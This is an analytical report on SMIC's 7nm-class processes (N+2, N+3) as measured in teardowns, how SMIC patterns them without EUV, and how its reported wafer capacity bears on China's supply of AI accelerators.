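# SMIC's advanced chip capacity and China's supply of AI chips

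## SMIC, process nodes and the parts of an AI chip

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is China's largest contract chipmaker and the main domestic source of the processor silicon in Chinese AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Its most important AI customer is Huawei, whose Ascend accelerators compete with Nvidia's in China. US export controls limit what China can buy from Nvidia, and since November 2026 they have also restricted Chinese designers' access to advanced production lines in Taiwan and South Korea. How much AI computing power China can build for itself therefore depends largely on how many wafers SMIC can process with its best technology and how many working accelerators those wafers yield.

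SMIC discloses little about either. According to an unnamed executive in Nikkei Asia's February 2026 report *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output to meet AI demand*, the company does not explicitly describe any of its plants as "advanced". Most figures in circulation are outsiders' estimates or come from anonymous sources.

### A foundry and its customers

A foundry manufactures chips that other companies have designed. *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026), an Economic Observer (经济观察报) article on where Chinese designers can now take their orders, notes that most of the country's "chipmakers" are fabless, meaning they design circuits but own no factory and can't deliver chips until a foundry makes them.

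SMIC's *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026) reports revenue of $5.5 billion for the first half of 2026 and ranks the company second in the world by 2025 sales among pure-play foundries, which sell no chips of their own. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) ranks it third for the third quarter of 2025 because its ranking includes Samsung, which also makes its own chips.

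These totals are a poor guide to AI accelerators because SMIC also makes display drivers, image sensors, power-management chips and much else. The most advanced technology named among the research projects in its interim report is 28nm, several generations behind what a modern accelerator needs. Revenue attributed to AI can also come from chips other than accelerators. Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, reported that co-chief executive Zhao Haijun credited AI-related chips for record third-quarter revenue of $3.19 billion, but his examples were BCD chips (a type common in power management), specialty memory and controllers. In its interim report, SMIC calls such products "AI peripheral chips".

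No shareholder owns a majority of SMIC. At 30 June 2026 the largest was the state-owned China Information and Communication Technology Group, with 13.50%. The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, the state's main vehicle for investing in chips, was second with 6.80%. The fund acquired part of its stake that month, when SMIC issued about 547 million shares to it and four Beijing investors in exchange for their 49% of a manufacturing subsidiary in Beijing.

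Besides the state's shareholding in SMIC, central and local governments help decide how much advanced capacity each chip designer receives, two people told Nikkei Asia. Huawei comes first, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's chip arm T-Head, Sugon, and then smaller designers such as Moore Threads and MetaX. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) adds Biren and Baidu's Kunlunxin to the firms that rely on SMIC for their high-end products. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) puts the number of contenders at fifteen by July 2026. Phone chips compete for the same production lines. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* describes SMIC as the manufacturer of both Huawei's Ascend accelerators and its Kirin phone processors.

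The queue has probably lengthened since. Until 19 November 2026, a Chinese designer could order a commercial chip at 16nm or below from a foreign foundry without an individual US licence if the foundry or an approved packaging firm certified that the chip had no more than 30 billion transistors. A new US rule ended that exemption, as 经济观察报 explains. TSMC, the leading foundry, based in Taiwan, then halted affected orders at 16nm and below unless the customer obtains a licence, according to two people cited in *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Another source told Reuters that some Chinese AI designers had still been using TSMC's 7nm process until 19 November. Those designers now need a production line in mainland China. Many of the other displaced orders are for phone, car and optical-network chips at 14nm or 16nm, and need not take up SMIC's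 7nm-class capacity.

### From wafer to accelerator

Chips are made on wafers, polished discs of silicon that are 12 inches (300 mm) across for advanced processors. A factory's capacity is usually measured in wafer starts per month (wpm), the number of wafers it begins to process each month. Each wafer takes months to finish, so a rise in starts increases chip deliveries only months later. SMIC reports its company-wide volumes in 8-inch equivalents, counting each 12-inch wafer as 2.25 of them, the ratio of the two areas. Reading these figures as 12-inch wafers would overstate the number of large wafers more than twofold.

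The factory builds the circuit in layers. For each layer, it lays down a film, coats the film with a light-sensitive resist, projects a pattern onto the resist through a mask, develops the resist, and etches away the material left uncovered. After dozens of rounds, the wafer carries a grid of identical circuits. SMIC then delivers the wafer to the customer or to a packaging and testing company the customer chooses. A saw cuts the wafer into separate pieces called dies.

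Yield is the share of dies that work. It falls steeply as dies get larger, because a larger area is more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model, defects occur at random with density *D*, and a die of area *A* has no defects with probability e^(−*DA*). Doubling the area squares the yield, so a process that gives 70% good dies at one size gives 49% at twice that size. AI processors are among the largest dies made, so an immature process lowers their yield more than it lowers the yield of phone chips.

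Packaging turns dies into a usable device. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, describes two core components: the logic die, which performs the calculations, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies that holds the data and supplies it to the logic die. Both usually sit on an interposer, a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring that links them through thousands of short connections. Ordinary memory on a circuit board cannot move data nearly as fast. LPDDR, a cheaper memory used in phones, can replace HBM for workloads that can run with lower bandwidth.

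A single logic die cannot exceed about 850 mm², roughly the largest field that a lithography machine can expose at once, so designers put several in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell joins two large logic dies to eight stacks of HBM, and Huawei's Ascend 950 has two smaller compute dies. The word "chip" can mean either one die or the whole accelerator, which often causes errors in production figures. Counting each die as a two-die accelerator doubles the apparent output.

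### What a node name does and does not mean

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Its name, such as 7nm, once corresponded roughly to a length on the chip, but no feature of a 7nm chip now has to measure seven nanometres. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), from the teardown laboratory of the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the finest wires on SMIC's N+3 process repeat every 32.5 nm. The equivalent figure for Intel's 18A process, whose name suggests 1.8 nm, is 36 nm. Yet the paper classes N+3 with TSMC's N6, a refinement of 7nm technology, and places it well behind the leading processes in performance and efficiency. A single dimension is not enough to rank two processes, because transistor density, speed, power consumption and manufacturing cost also matter.

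SMIC calls its 7nm-class generations N+1, N+2 and N+3. These names don't include a length in nanometres, and other sources supply their own equivalents. Nikkei Asia describes N+3 as an enhanced 7nm process meant to perform like a 5nm one. The term "advanced" also has no fixed boundary. Nikkei Asia applies it to 10nm and below, but for AI chips the useful boundary is 7nm-class logic and denser, because most leading accelerators use it.

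A factory's light source is the first limit on how fine a pattern it can print. Under the standard rule, the smallest printable half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) is *k*λ/NA, where λ is the wavelength, NA describes how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and *k* is at least 0.25 in a single exposure. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nm light and have an NA of 1.35, so their limit is about 36 nm, or one line every 72 nm. Standard extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines have a smaller NA of 0.33, but their 13.5 nm light lowers the limit to about 10 nm, or one line every 20 nm. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and SMIC has no access to them.

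It gets below the DUV limit through multipatterning, which builds one fine pattern out of several coarser steps. STEEL Team and colleagues reconstructed an example from the fins of N+3, the thin ridges of silicon that form its transistors:

1. The DUV machine prints temporary lines 128 nm apart, well within its reach.
2. The factory coats the sides of each line with a thin film and removes the line itself. Two walls of film remain where one line stood, so the spacing is now 64 nm.
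3. It repeats the trick with those walls as the starting lines, and the spacing falls to 32 nm.

More masks then cut away the lines the circuit does not need. Other layers may need two or more exposures, each of which must be aligned with the last to within a few nanometres. An EUV machine can often replace these steps with a single exposure.

Multipatterning works, but it reduces capacity. Every extra step occupies machines that could be processing another wafer, and adds a chance of misalignment or contamination. Epoch AI expects further scaling with DUV to lower SMIC's throughput and increase its costs and process risk. A move to a denser process can therefore fit more transistors on each wafer while reducing how many wafers the same equipment can finish.

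### How SMIC reached 7nm-class production

Until 2020, Huawei did not need SMIC for its best chips. It was one of TSMC's largest customers and, according to STEEL Team and colleagues, the only customer using TSMC's first EUV process. US controls ended that relationship in late 2020.

The US Department of Commerce put SMIC on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American exporters need a licence to supply, on 18 December 2020. The department would presume denial of licences for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10nm and below. It would review applications for everything else case by case, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS adds 70 entities to Entity List including many in China*. The Defense Department had already named SMIC a Chinese military company, and Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 60 Companies to Its Entity List Including China's SMIC* (2020) links that label to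 a presidential ban on American investment in such firms.

Officials presented the export limits as preemptive. In Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List Including China's SMIC* (2020), one official describes SMIC as mainly a producer of older chips that "certainly would need a U.S. tool" to reach production at 10nm. But the word "uniquely" in the limits left a wide gap, because much of the equipment on a 7nm line, including DUV lithography, is also standard for 28nm.

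In 2022 the teardown firm TechInsights found 7nm-class features in an SMIC-made bitcoin-mining processor sold as MinerVa. Abt, in *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, called this a big jump because the last SMIC technology TechInsights had seen was 14nm. Abt also cautioned that taking a chip apart does not show which machines made it, and expected SMIC's capacity for such chips to be very limited. A mining chip is an easy first product because it repeats one simple circuit many times.

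The Kirin 9000S of 2023 was a harder test because it was a full smartphone processor on N+2. With it, Huawei returned to using its own processors after a period of buying them from the American company Qualcomm. Two more Kirin generations also used N+2. In late 2025, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the denser N+3 in the Kirin 9030, the processor of the Mate 80 Pro Max phone. Reuters' *Huawei's latest handset uses improved China-made chip, report shows* (2025) reported TechInsights' judgement that the chip still trailed TSMC and Samsung.

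SMIC can make 7nm-class chips without EUV, but a teardown of one phone cannot show how many wafers the factory runs, how many it discards, or how many are used for AI chips.

### The estimate as a chain

An estimate of AI chip output starts from the wafers that SMIC processes each month on a suitable node. Multiplying by the share that goes to AI processors, the number of dies per wafer and the die yield gives the supply of working logic dies. Division by the number of dies in each accelerator then gives the number of accelerators for which there is enough logic. Each also needs its memory and a place on a packaging line, and some packages fail:

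accelerators = package yield × the smallest of (accelerators that the logic dies allow, accelerators that the memory allows, accelerators that the packaging lines can assemble)

The last step is to multiply the number of accelerators by the performance of each one. A common unit of performance is the H100-equivalent, which is the rated throughput of one Nvidia H100, first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI puts the Ascend 950DT, a version of Huawei's current flagship, at roughly half an H100.

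A hypothetical example shows how each step affects output. Suppose a foundry starts 10,000 advanced wafers a month and uses 60% of them for AI chips. At 100 dies per wafer and a 50% yield, it gets 300,000 good dies, enough for 150,000 two-die accelerators. If there is enough memory for 80,000 accelerators and packaging capacity for 120,000, memory limits assembly to 80,000. If 90% of the packages work, the month's output is 72,000 accelerators, or 36,000 H100-equivalents if each counts as half an H100.

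If the foundry now doubles its wafers, output stays at 72,000 and the surplus dies go into storage. If the memory supply doubles instead, output rises to 108,000, where packaging becomes the limit. The scarcest input limits output, though a company can exceed that limit for a while by using dies or memory stockpiled in earlier years. Huawei's sales therefore do not measure SMIC's production. Many earlier Ascend accelerators contained logic dies from TSMC.

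Epoch AI estimates that HBM is Huawei's scarcest input in 2026. If so, extra wafers from SMIC can add to this year's output only to the extent that Huawei finds more HBM or the wafers go into accelerators that use another kind of memory. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2028 as Chinese production grows, and the weaker performance of each Huawei chip will then start to matter more.

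## Identifying which process SMIC is producing

The number of processors that fit on a wafer depends on how small SMIC can make their circuits, so an estimate of its output has to start with the process. TechInsights noted when it examined the Kirin 9030 that SMIC has no public roadmap naming a 5nm or 6nm node. The best evidence comes from laboratories that buy phones and cut open their processors.

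### How a laboratory identifies a process

In 2023 TechInsights took about a day to identify SMIC's N+2 process in the chip from Huawei's Mate 60 Pro. Distinctive features on the die suggested that SMIC had made it. The first measurements showed structures finer than in SMIC's 14nm process but coarser than in 5nm chips. The analysts then measured the spacing of the transistor gates, the fins and the lowest wires, and concluded that the chip had 7nm features.

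The laboratory gets these numbers by cutting a very thin cross-section from the die and measuring the spacing of its repeating structures under an electron microscope. A slice across the fins shows the fins and the even-numbered wiring layers, and a slice at right angles to it shows the gates and the odd-numbered layers.

Two of the dimensions set the size of a standard cell, a small block of transistors that designers use to build logic. Gate pitch, the distance from one gate to the next, determines the cell's width. Cell height is the height of the rows in which the cells sit. Clarke reports in *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights* that TechInsights used both dimensions to class N+1, SMIC's first process of this kind, with the 7nm processes of Intel, TSMC and Samsung, although N+1's gates, fins and wires were more widely spaced than usual.

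A slice shows only one spot on a chip, and analysts can misread it. When STEEL Team and colleagues cut into the Kirin 9030 Pro's graphics processor, they hit a block of memory beside the logic. Its rows had three fins of one polarity and five of the other, so it looked like an unusual logic cell until X-ray spectroscopy showed that it was memory.

### The dimensions of N+3

STEEL Team and colleagues published their teardown in June 2026. For comparison, they cut open MediaTek's Helio G99, a processor for cheap phones that TSMC makes on N6. N6 is a comparable process, but TSMC could use EUV machines for it. In the table, M0 is the lowest wiring layer, followed by M1 and M2. Most of the N+2 dimensions are calculated from the percentage changes they report.

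| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Cell height | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| M0 pitch | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| M1 pitch | 42 nm | 38 nm | 57 nm |
| M2 pitch | 42 nm | 40 nm | 40 nm |
| Transistors per mm² | about 93 million | 113.4 million | 107.7 million |

The densities in the last row use the Bohr metric, named after the Intel engineer Mark Bohr. It combines two common cells, a two-input NAND gate and a scan flip-flop, which stores one bit:

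density = 0.6 × (NAND transistors ÷ NAND area) + 0.4 × (flip-flop transistors ÷ flip-flop area)

The published N+3 figure follows if the NAND gate has 4 transistors and is 3 gate pitches wide, and the flip-flop has 32 transistors and is 19 gate pitches wide. The NAND gate then covers 3 × 57 × 228 = 38,988 nm², which gives 102.6 million transistors per square millimetre. The flip-flop covers 19 × 57 × 228 = 246,924 nm², which gives 129.6 million. Weighting the two densities 60 to 40 gives 113.4 million. The same assumptions reproduce the N6 figure and give about 93 million for N+2.

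The metric is calculated from two lengths, gate pitch and cell height, and nobody has counted the transistors on the Kirin. N+3 and N6 have the same gate pitch, so all of N+3's 5% lead over N6 comes from its shorter cells. Real chips are less dense than these calculated maximums. In the Kirin 9030 Pro's largest cache, for example, the memory arrays reach only 66% of the density that the size of a single memory cell would allow.

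### How much smaller a circuit gets

The step from N+2 to N+3 reduces the area of a cell to

(57 × 228) ÷ (63 × 252) = 0.82

of what it was. The same circuit needs about 18% less silicon, or equivalently, 22% more transistors fit in the same area.

The measured blocks agree fairly well with this. Huawei's middle processor core, whose design barely changed between the Kirin 9020 on N+2 and the Kirin 9030 on N+3, shrank by about 22%. STEEL Team and colleagues attribute most of that reduction to the process and the rest probably to better layout. The largest core, called the prime core, shrank by 21%, excluding its private cache. The cache arrays they compared directly shrank by 17% to 18%, but N+2's memory cells were unusually large, so part of that reduction only brought them closer to a normal size. Each graphics unit shrank by about 28% even though Huawei added ray-tracing hardware to it,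 which is more than the process alone can explain.

The higher density did not give SMIC more phone processors per wafer. Huawei used the space for another middle core, two more graphics units and larger caches, so the die stayed at about 140 mm². The Kirin 9000S of 2023 was smaller, at 107 mm². An AI chip designer can likewise use a denser process to get more dies from each wafer or to put more computing hardware on each die. An estimate that includes both gains in full for N+3 counts the same 22% twice.

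### Printing a 32.5 nm pitch without EUV

One round of spacer patterning, the coating technique that SMIC uses for its fins, halves DUV's 72 nm limit to 36 nm. N+3's M1 and M2 wires, at 38 and 40 nm, are just above 36 nm, and STEEL Team and colleagues found them consistent with one round. The M0 wires, at 32.5 nm, are too fine for one round and need two, a method called self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP).

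Wires are more complicated to make this way than fins, because copper has to fill a trench. The recipe for N+3 is not public. A patent application that SMIC filed in October 2024 describes a version for wires, which the lithography writer chentfred, in *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, takes apart mask by mask. With N+3's spacing, the sequence would run roughly as follows:

1. The DUV machine prints temporary lines, called cores, 130 nm apart.
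2. The factory deposits a film on both sides of each core and removes the core, which leaves two thin walls.
3. It deposits a second film on both sides of every wall. Gaps remain where each core stood and between neighbouring cores.
4. It fills the gaps. The first walls and the filled gaps now mark where the wires will go, and the second film marks the insulation between them. There are four wire positions in every 130 nm, or one every 32.5 nm.
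5. Further masks block the places where a wire has to end, because the steps so far produce only long parallel lines.
6. The factory etches the trenches and fills them with copper.

The method is called self-aligned because film thickness sets the spacing, so the machine does not have to place four separate exposures side by side. The blocking masks still have to align with lines already on the wafer. SMIC's application needs one mask for the cores and up to four more for cutting and blocking. *SiCarrier's SAQP-Class Patterning Technique*, by chentfred, explains that a patented scheme from the Chinese equipment maker SiCarrier would need only three masks in total if designers accept limits on where wires may break.

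SAQP could in principle produce pitches well below those SMIC has shipped. chentfred puts its limit with the best DUV machines at 19 nm, and SMIC aims for 24 nm in its patent application. The application is evidence of what SMIC's engineers are considering, but not of whether a factory can run the process at an acceptable cost.

The cross-sections show some signs of difficulty at the 32.5 nm pitch. The M0 trenches narrow towards the bottom more visibly than the M1 and M2 trenches on the same chip. A slight taper helps copper fill a trench without leaving voids, but STEEL Team and colleagues attribute the size of the M0 taper to the tight pitch and the trenches' depth relative to their width. The wire widths also alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm because SAQP forms neighbouring lines in different ways.

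Some of N+3's density comes from cell design rather than finer printing. A transistor's gate needs an electrical contact, and older designs place it to one side, over an insulating strip where a misplaced contact can do less harm. N+3 places it directly above the working part of the transistor, which is called contact over active gate. The cell no longer needs room at the side, so it can be shorter. The N6 chip still has its contacts at the side. Both N+3 and N6 also save area by using only two fins per transistor and by separating neighbouring cells with a single narrow break.

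STEEL Team and colleagues found only this two-fin type of cell in the Kirin. TSMC's N6 also offers a larger three-fin type, which designers use where a circuit has to switch faster. SMIC's fins are taller and narrower than TSMC's, which gives the gate better control over the current but makes them harder to manufacture. Their height is about 9.5 times their width, compared with 7.8 times for TSMC's, though these measurements come from only a handful of cuts.

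### Why Intel's looser pitch belongs to a denser process

The spacing between N+3's finest wires is smaller than the 36 nm in Panther Lake, a processor Intel makes on its 18A process. But N+3 fits 38% fewer transistors into a given area than 18A's high-density cells do.

M0 wires mostly connect points within one cell, and their spacing is only one of several things that determine the cell's height. From SMIC's N+2 process to N+3, the M0 pitch fell by 19%, but the cell height fell by only 9.5%. N+2 has four signal wires between the two power lines that bound each row, and N+3 has five. The extra wire makes a cell easier to connect, but it takes up some of the height that the finer pitch saved.

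Intel also has less need for a fine pitch. On 18A, power reaches the transistors through the back of the wafer, which frees the front for signals. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* reports Intel's estimate that this raises density by roughly 10% while allowing the front wires to be further apart. The process supports a 32 nm pitch, but Panther Lake relies heavily on larger, faster cells that do not require it. Intel's transistors are also a newer type, with the gate wrapped all the way round the channel.

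### Speed and power

Density is a poor guide to how much energy a circuit uses, and the Kirin 9030 Pro is much further behind in energy efficiency than in density. STEEL Team and colleagues compared results from several testers and found that its prime core draws 4.5 W. Apple's efficiency core, the small core that handles light work in its phones and computers, is 20% faster on integer tasks and draws 1 W. Apple's core therefore does about 5.4 times as much integer work per unit of energy.

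That ratio overstates the difference between the factories. A core running near its top speed needs a higher voltage, and power rises steeply with voltage, so a slower-clocked core looks better on this measure whoever makes it. A comparison at equal power is fairer. The large core of Apple's M1, from 2020, uses about as much power as Huawei's prime core and is 57% faster. This gap partly reflects design as well as manufacturing, since Huawei's core design is several years behind and does about as much per clock cycle as a design that Arm released in 2021. Nobody has published tests of the same circuit on N+3 and on a TSMC process, which would separate the effects of manufacturing and design.

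The change from N+2 to N+3 improved energy efficiency in some cores but not others. The smallest cores became 45% more efficient on integer work, while the middle cores became 7% less efficient because Huawei made them faster by using more power. Graphics improved most. In one benchmark, the new graphics processor is 70% faster than its predecessor, close to the 67% expected from 50% more units and an 11% higher clock speed. Like graphics processors, AI accelerators gain speed by running many units in parallel, so N+3 could be more useful for them than the weak single-core results suggest, provided that the system can supply the power and remove the heat.

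### Whether N+3 is a 5nm process

Many reports call N+3 a 5nm process, a label that was in use before anyone had seen the process in a product. In June 2025, TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) refuted rumours that a new Huawei laptop contained a 5nm chip, and referred to N+3 as "5nm (N+3)".

TechInsights changed its description of N+3 once it had a chip to measure. In December 2025 it called N+3 a scaled version of SMIC's 7nm-class technology and "significantly less scaled" than the commercial 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. A week later, its *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) said that N+3's performance was "approaching 5nm-class technology", but that phrase comes from a summary of the whole phone that gives no measurements. TechInsights' later analysis of the manufacturing steps, *HiSilicon Kirin 9030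 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, repeats the original finding on density.

STEEL Team and colleagues treat a density of about 138 million transistors per square millimetre as equal to TSMC's N5. Based on SemiAnalysis's figures, SMIC's N+3 is 18% less dense. In this rough comparison, N+3's density is about a fifth of the way from N6 to N5.

Other outlets differ mainly in where they place N+3 relative to established nodes. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* compares it with improved 7nm processes such as TSMC's N7. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is armed with China's most advanced process node* puts it between 7nm and 5nm, nearer to 7nm. Tom's Hardware also inferred from TechInsights' wording that the gate pitch had hardly changed since N+2, but a later measurement found 57 nm, against 63 nm for N+2.

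The density measurements are the better guide, and they make N+3 a 7nm-class process. When capacity reports list "7nm" and "5nm" production separately, the "5nm" figure probably refers to N+3, which is not comparable to the 5nm process TSMC introduced in 2020. Dies-per-wafer calculations that assume TSMC's 5nm density for SMIC would overstate the number of transistors on each wafer by about a fifth.

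### N+4 and N+5

No published teardown has found a process beyond N+3. The most recent candidate for a more advanced process was the Kirin 9050 Pro, launched in September 2026. At the launch, Huawei attributed the chip's higher density to stacking, not to a finer process (TechNode, *Huawei unveils Kirin 9050 Pro chip*, 2026). Three months before the launch, *New Kirin SoC In The Mate 90 Said To Match TSMC’s 3nm* (Sohail, 2026) had reported a rumour that Huawei's next phone chip might equal TSMC's 3nm node.

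A teardown in October supported Huawei's account. *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, by Bùi, reports that the technology video channel Geekerwan had a laboratory cut the chip open and found two dies bonded face to face. The main computing die is made on N+3, and the die with most of the cache and the external connections is made on N+2. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed the processes. N+2's cells are 16% larger than those of TSMC's N6, so Bùi's description of the two processes as roughly equal is generous.

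Huawei calls this way of splitting a circuit between layers LogicFolding. It increases the number of transistors per square millimetre of package, but not per square millimetre of wafer. A stacked chip needs two dies, which here come from different SMIC processes. A dies-per-wafer calculation therefore cannot use density claims for such chips.

What the next processes might look like is a projection by STEEL Team and colleagues, who worked out which dimensions SMIC could still reduce with DUV. For N+4 they assume a gate pitch of 54 nm and a cell height of 198 nm. That gives 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, equal to TSMC's N5, and cells 18% smaller than those of N+3. The gain would be about as large as the last one but harder to achieve:

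- The cells would have to go back to four M0 signal wires, which leaves less room for connections. chentfred argues that an odd number keeps the mask count down, so four might also need more masks.
- The M2 pitch would have to fall to about 35 nm, below the limit for one round of spacers, so a second wiring layer would need SAQP.
- M1 would probably become the third such layer, at 36 nm. SMIC could avoid this by spacing the M1 wires as widely as the gates, but designers would lose flexibility.
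- The two types of transistor in each cell would have to sit closer together, as they do on Intel 4 and TSMC's 3nm processes.

They think each of these steps is plausible alone, but that the combination makes N+4 harder than N+3 was. They expect N+4 to take longer and cost more.

The projection for N+5 assumes that SMIC moves the power wiring and some transistor contacts to the back of the wafer. With a gate pitch of 53 nm and a cell height of 170 nm, density would reach 163.6 million transistors per square millimeter, about the same as Intel 18A's larger, high-performance cells. Some wires on the front could then return to wider spacing. But SMIC would have to thin the wafer, align patterns on its back with transistors on its front, and add metal on both sides. Neither N+4 nor N+5 has a known production date, so an estimate of output for 2026 or 2027 should assume N+2 and N+3.

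### From a phone processor to an AI chip

A phone teardown can't show SMIC's yield, because the laboratory examines only a die that passed testing. Phone sales can indicate how many good Kirin dies Huawei used, but calculating how many wafers SMIC started also requires the yield. A cross-section doesn't show what a wafer costs either, although the number of patterning steps suggests that N+3 is expensive for its density.

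Abt's caution that a teardown does not show which machines made a chip also applies to N+3. STEEL Team and colleagues could tell double patterning from quadruple patterning in their images, but they did not use the cross-sections to assign any layer to EUV or DUV light. The conclusion that SMIC made N+3 without EUV is based on the export restrictions and on the use of SAQP where an EUV machine would make it unnecessary.

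The largest uncertainty for AI chips is die size. At about 140 mm², the Kirin 9030 Pro is about one-sixth of the largest die that a lithography machine can expose. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argues that N+3 will not be viable for data-centre processors, because DUV's limitations and the newness of the process will cause low yields on much larger dies. Rajesh Krishnamurthy, a TechInsights analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware, likewise expected "significant yield challenges" from the tight metal pitch. Both forecasts come from people who know the chip's structure in detail, but neither gives a measured defect rate. Designers can also divide an accelerator into smaller dies, and yields usually improve as a factory gains experience with a process. The forecasts are a good reason not to use the Kirin's yield, which is unknown, to estimate how many AI chips an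 N+3 wafer would produce, but they do not establish that SMIC cannot make AI chips on N+3.

The use of N+2 or N+3 is also becoming weaker evidence that SMIC made a chip. STEEL Team and colleagues report that SMIC is licensing both processes to HLMC, part of the rival Hua Hong group, at the government's direction. If HLMC begins volume production, China's supply of N+2 and N+3 wafers will be larger than SMIC's output.

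## Counting SMIC's advanced wafer capacity

SMIC does not publish how many N+2 and N+3 wafers it can start each month, but it reports its total capacity each quarter. Those totals help show which outside figures for its advanced capacity are plausible.

### SMIC's reported totals

SMIC (2026) reported a monthly capacity of 1,096,500 wafers in 8-inch equivalents for the second quarter of 2026, or about 487,000 in 12-inch equivalents after dividing by 2.25. Capacity rose to 1,116,800 in the third quarter, or about 496,000 in 12-inch equivalents, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). The table below also covers the two preceding quarters. Its row for late 2025 comes from Pan and Goh's *SMIC to add wafer capacity as new equipment lifts depreciation* (2026), and the latest shipments come from 文's *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布* (2026).

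| Quarter | Monthly capacity, 8-inch equivalents | Monthly capacity, 12-inch equivalents | Utilisation | Wafers shipped, 8-inch equivalents | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 1.06 million | about 471,000 | 95.7% | 2.51 million | $8.1 billion in all of 2025 |
| Q1 2026 | 1,078,250 | about 479,000 | 93.1% | 2.51 million | $1.56 billion |
| Q2 2026 | 1,096,500 | about 487,000 | 93.7% | 2.87 million | $1.84 billion |
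| Q3 2026 | 1,116,800 | about 496,000 | 97.3% | 3.03 million | $1.09 billion |

In February 2026, Zhao told investors that SMIC had added 50,000 12-inch wafers of monthly capacity in 2025 and would add about 40,000 in 2026. SMIC reported adding nearly 16,800 in the first half of the year (中芯国际, 2026). It added another 9,000 in the third quarter, bringing the total to about 25,800. To reach 40,000, SMIC would have to add some 14,000 in the fourth quarter, more than in any other quarter this year. In November, Zhao still expected to carry out the plan, but he warned that late equipment deliveries could disrupt the year's capital spending (东方财富网, *中芯国际联合CEO赵海军：全年销售收入预计超120亿美元 同比增长近三成*, 2026).

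Spending is further behind than capacity. SMIC planned to match its 2025 spending of $8.1 billion, but by September it had spent about $4.5 billion. In the second and third quarters, it also invested almost $2.3 billion in associates, which are companies it partly owns but does not control. According to 凤凰网, SMIC did not disclose who received the third-quarter money. Some of its associates are investment funds. If others are building factories, SMIC's own capacity total would probably exclude those factories.

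SMIC's spending per wafer of added capacity is weak evidence of how advanced that capacity is. In 2025 the company spent $162,000 for each monthly wafer of capacity it added. A high figure could point to expensive advanced lines, but SMIC buys tools well before it can use them, so part of one year's spending goes toward another year's capacity. Zhao said in February that the company had bought some critical equipment early and was still waiting for the machines that go with it.

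SMIC defines utilisation as wafers out of its factories divided by estimated capacity. Utilisation of 97.3% in the third quarter implies output of about 3.26 million wafers, but SMIC shipped 3.03 million. Its inventories grew by about $465 million over the same period, so unsold or unfinished wafers may account for part of the gap.

### What the totals leave out

SMIC reports its revenue by region, type of service, application and wafer size, but it doesn't break down revenue or capacity by process node.

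The figure of 496,000 wafers a month includes SMIC's 8-inch capacity, converted to 12-inch equivalents. The 12-inch lines brought in 78.9% of wafer revenue in the third quarter. If they also had 78.9% of the capacity, SMIC could start about 390,000 12-inch wafers a month. The true number is probably lower, because SMIC makes its most expensive chips on 12-inch wafers, which should therefore bring in more revenue per unit of area. Most of the 12-inch lines run mature processes.

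SMIC counts "standard logic" wafers, but the definition in its interim report covers only how to convert between wafer sizes. A 7nm-class wafer might count as several standard wafers rather than one, because it occupies more equipment than an ordinary wafer. Any comparison between SMIC's total and an outside estimate of advanced wafers has to allow for both possibilities.

### Why "AI-related" sales are weak evidence

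SMIC's growth in 2026 has come largely from AI, but apparently not from accelerators. AnySilicon's *SMIC Q2 2026 Revenue Surpasses $3 Billion* (2026) reports that management attributed the rise in second-quarter shipments mainly to AI-related chips other than CPUs and GPUs. An AI server needs chips to regulate its power, control its parts and move its data, and SMIC can make most of these on old processes.

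Management also told investors that revenue from AI-supporting products, computers and tablets, and industrial and automotive chips grew by roughly 40% in one quarter. SMIC's published percentages give almost the same result without a separate AI category. Wafer revenue rose 39% for computers and tablets, from about $320 million to $444 million, and 42% for industrial and automotive chips, from $329 million to $469 million. None of SMIC's five application categories covers servers or data centres, so its accounts do not show which category would include revenue from an Ascend die.

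SMIC also says the AI boom directly raised demand in power management and data transmission. It adds that the boom squeezed the supply of two types of flash memory, NOR and SLC NAND, which brought more orders to its flash lines. Zhao said in August that customers had booked SMIC's BCD power-management capacity through the end of 2027, according to TrendForce's *China's Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026). He was considering more equipment for existing factories because demand for these mature supporting chips had exceeded expectations. Some of the capacity SMIC adds in response would be no use for making accelerators.

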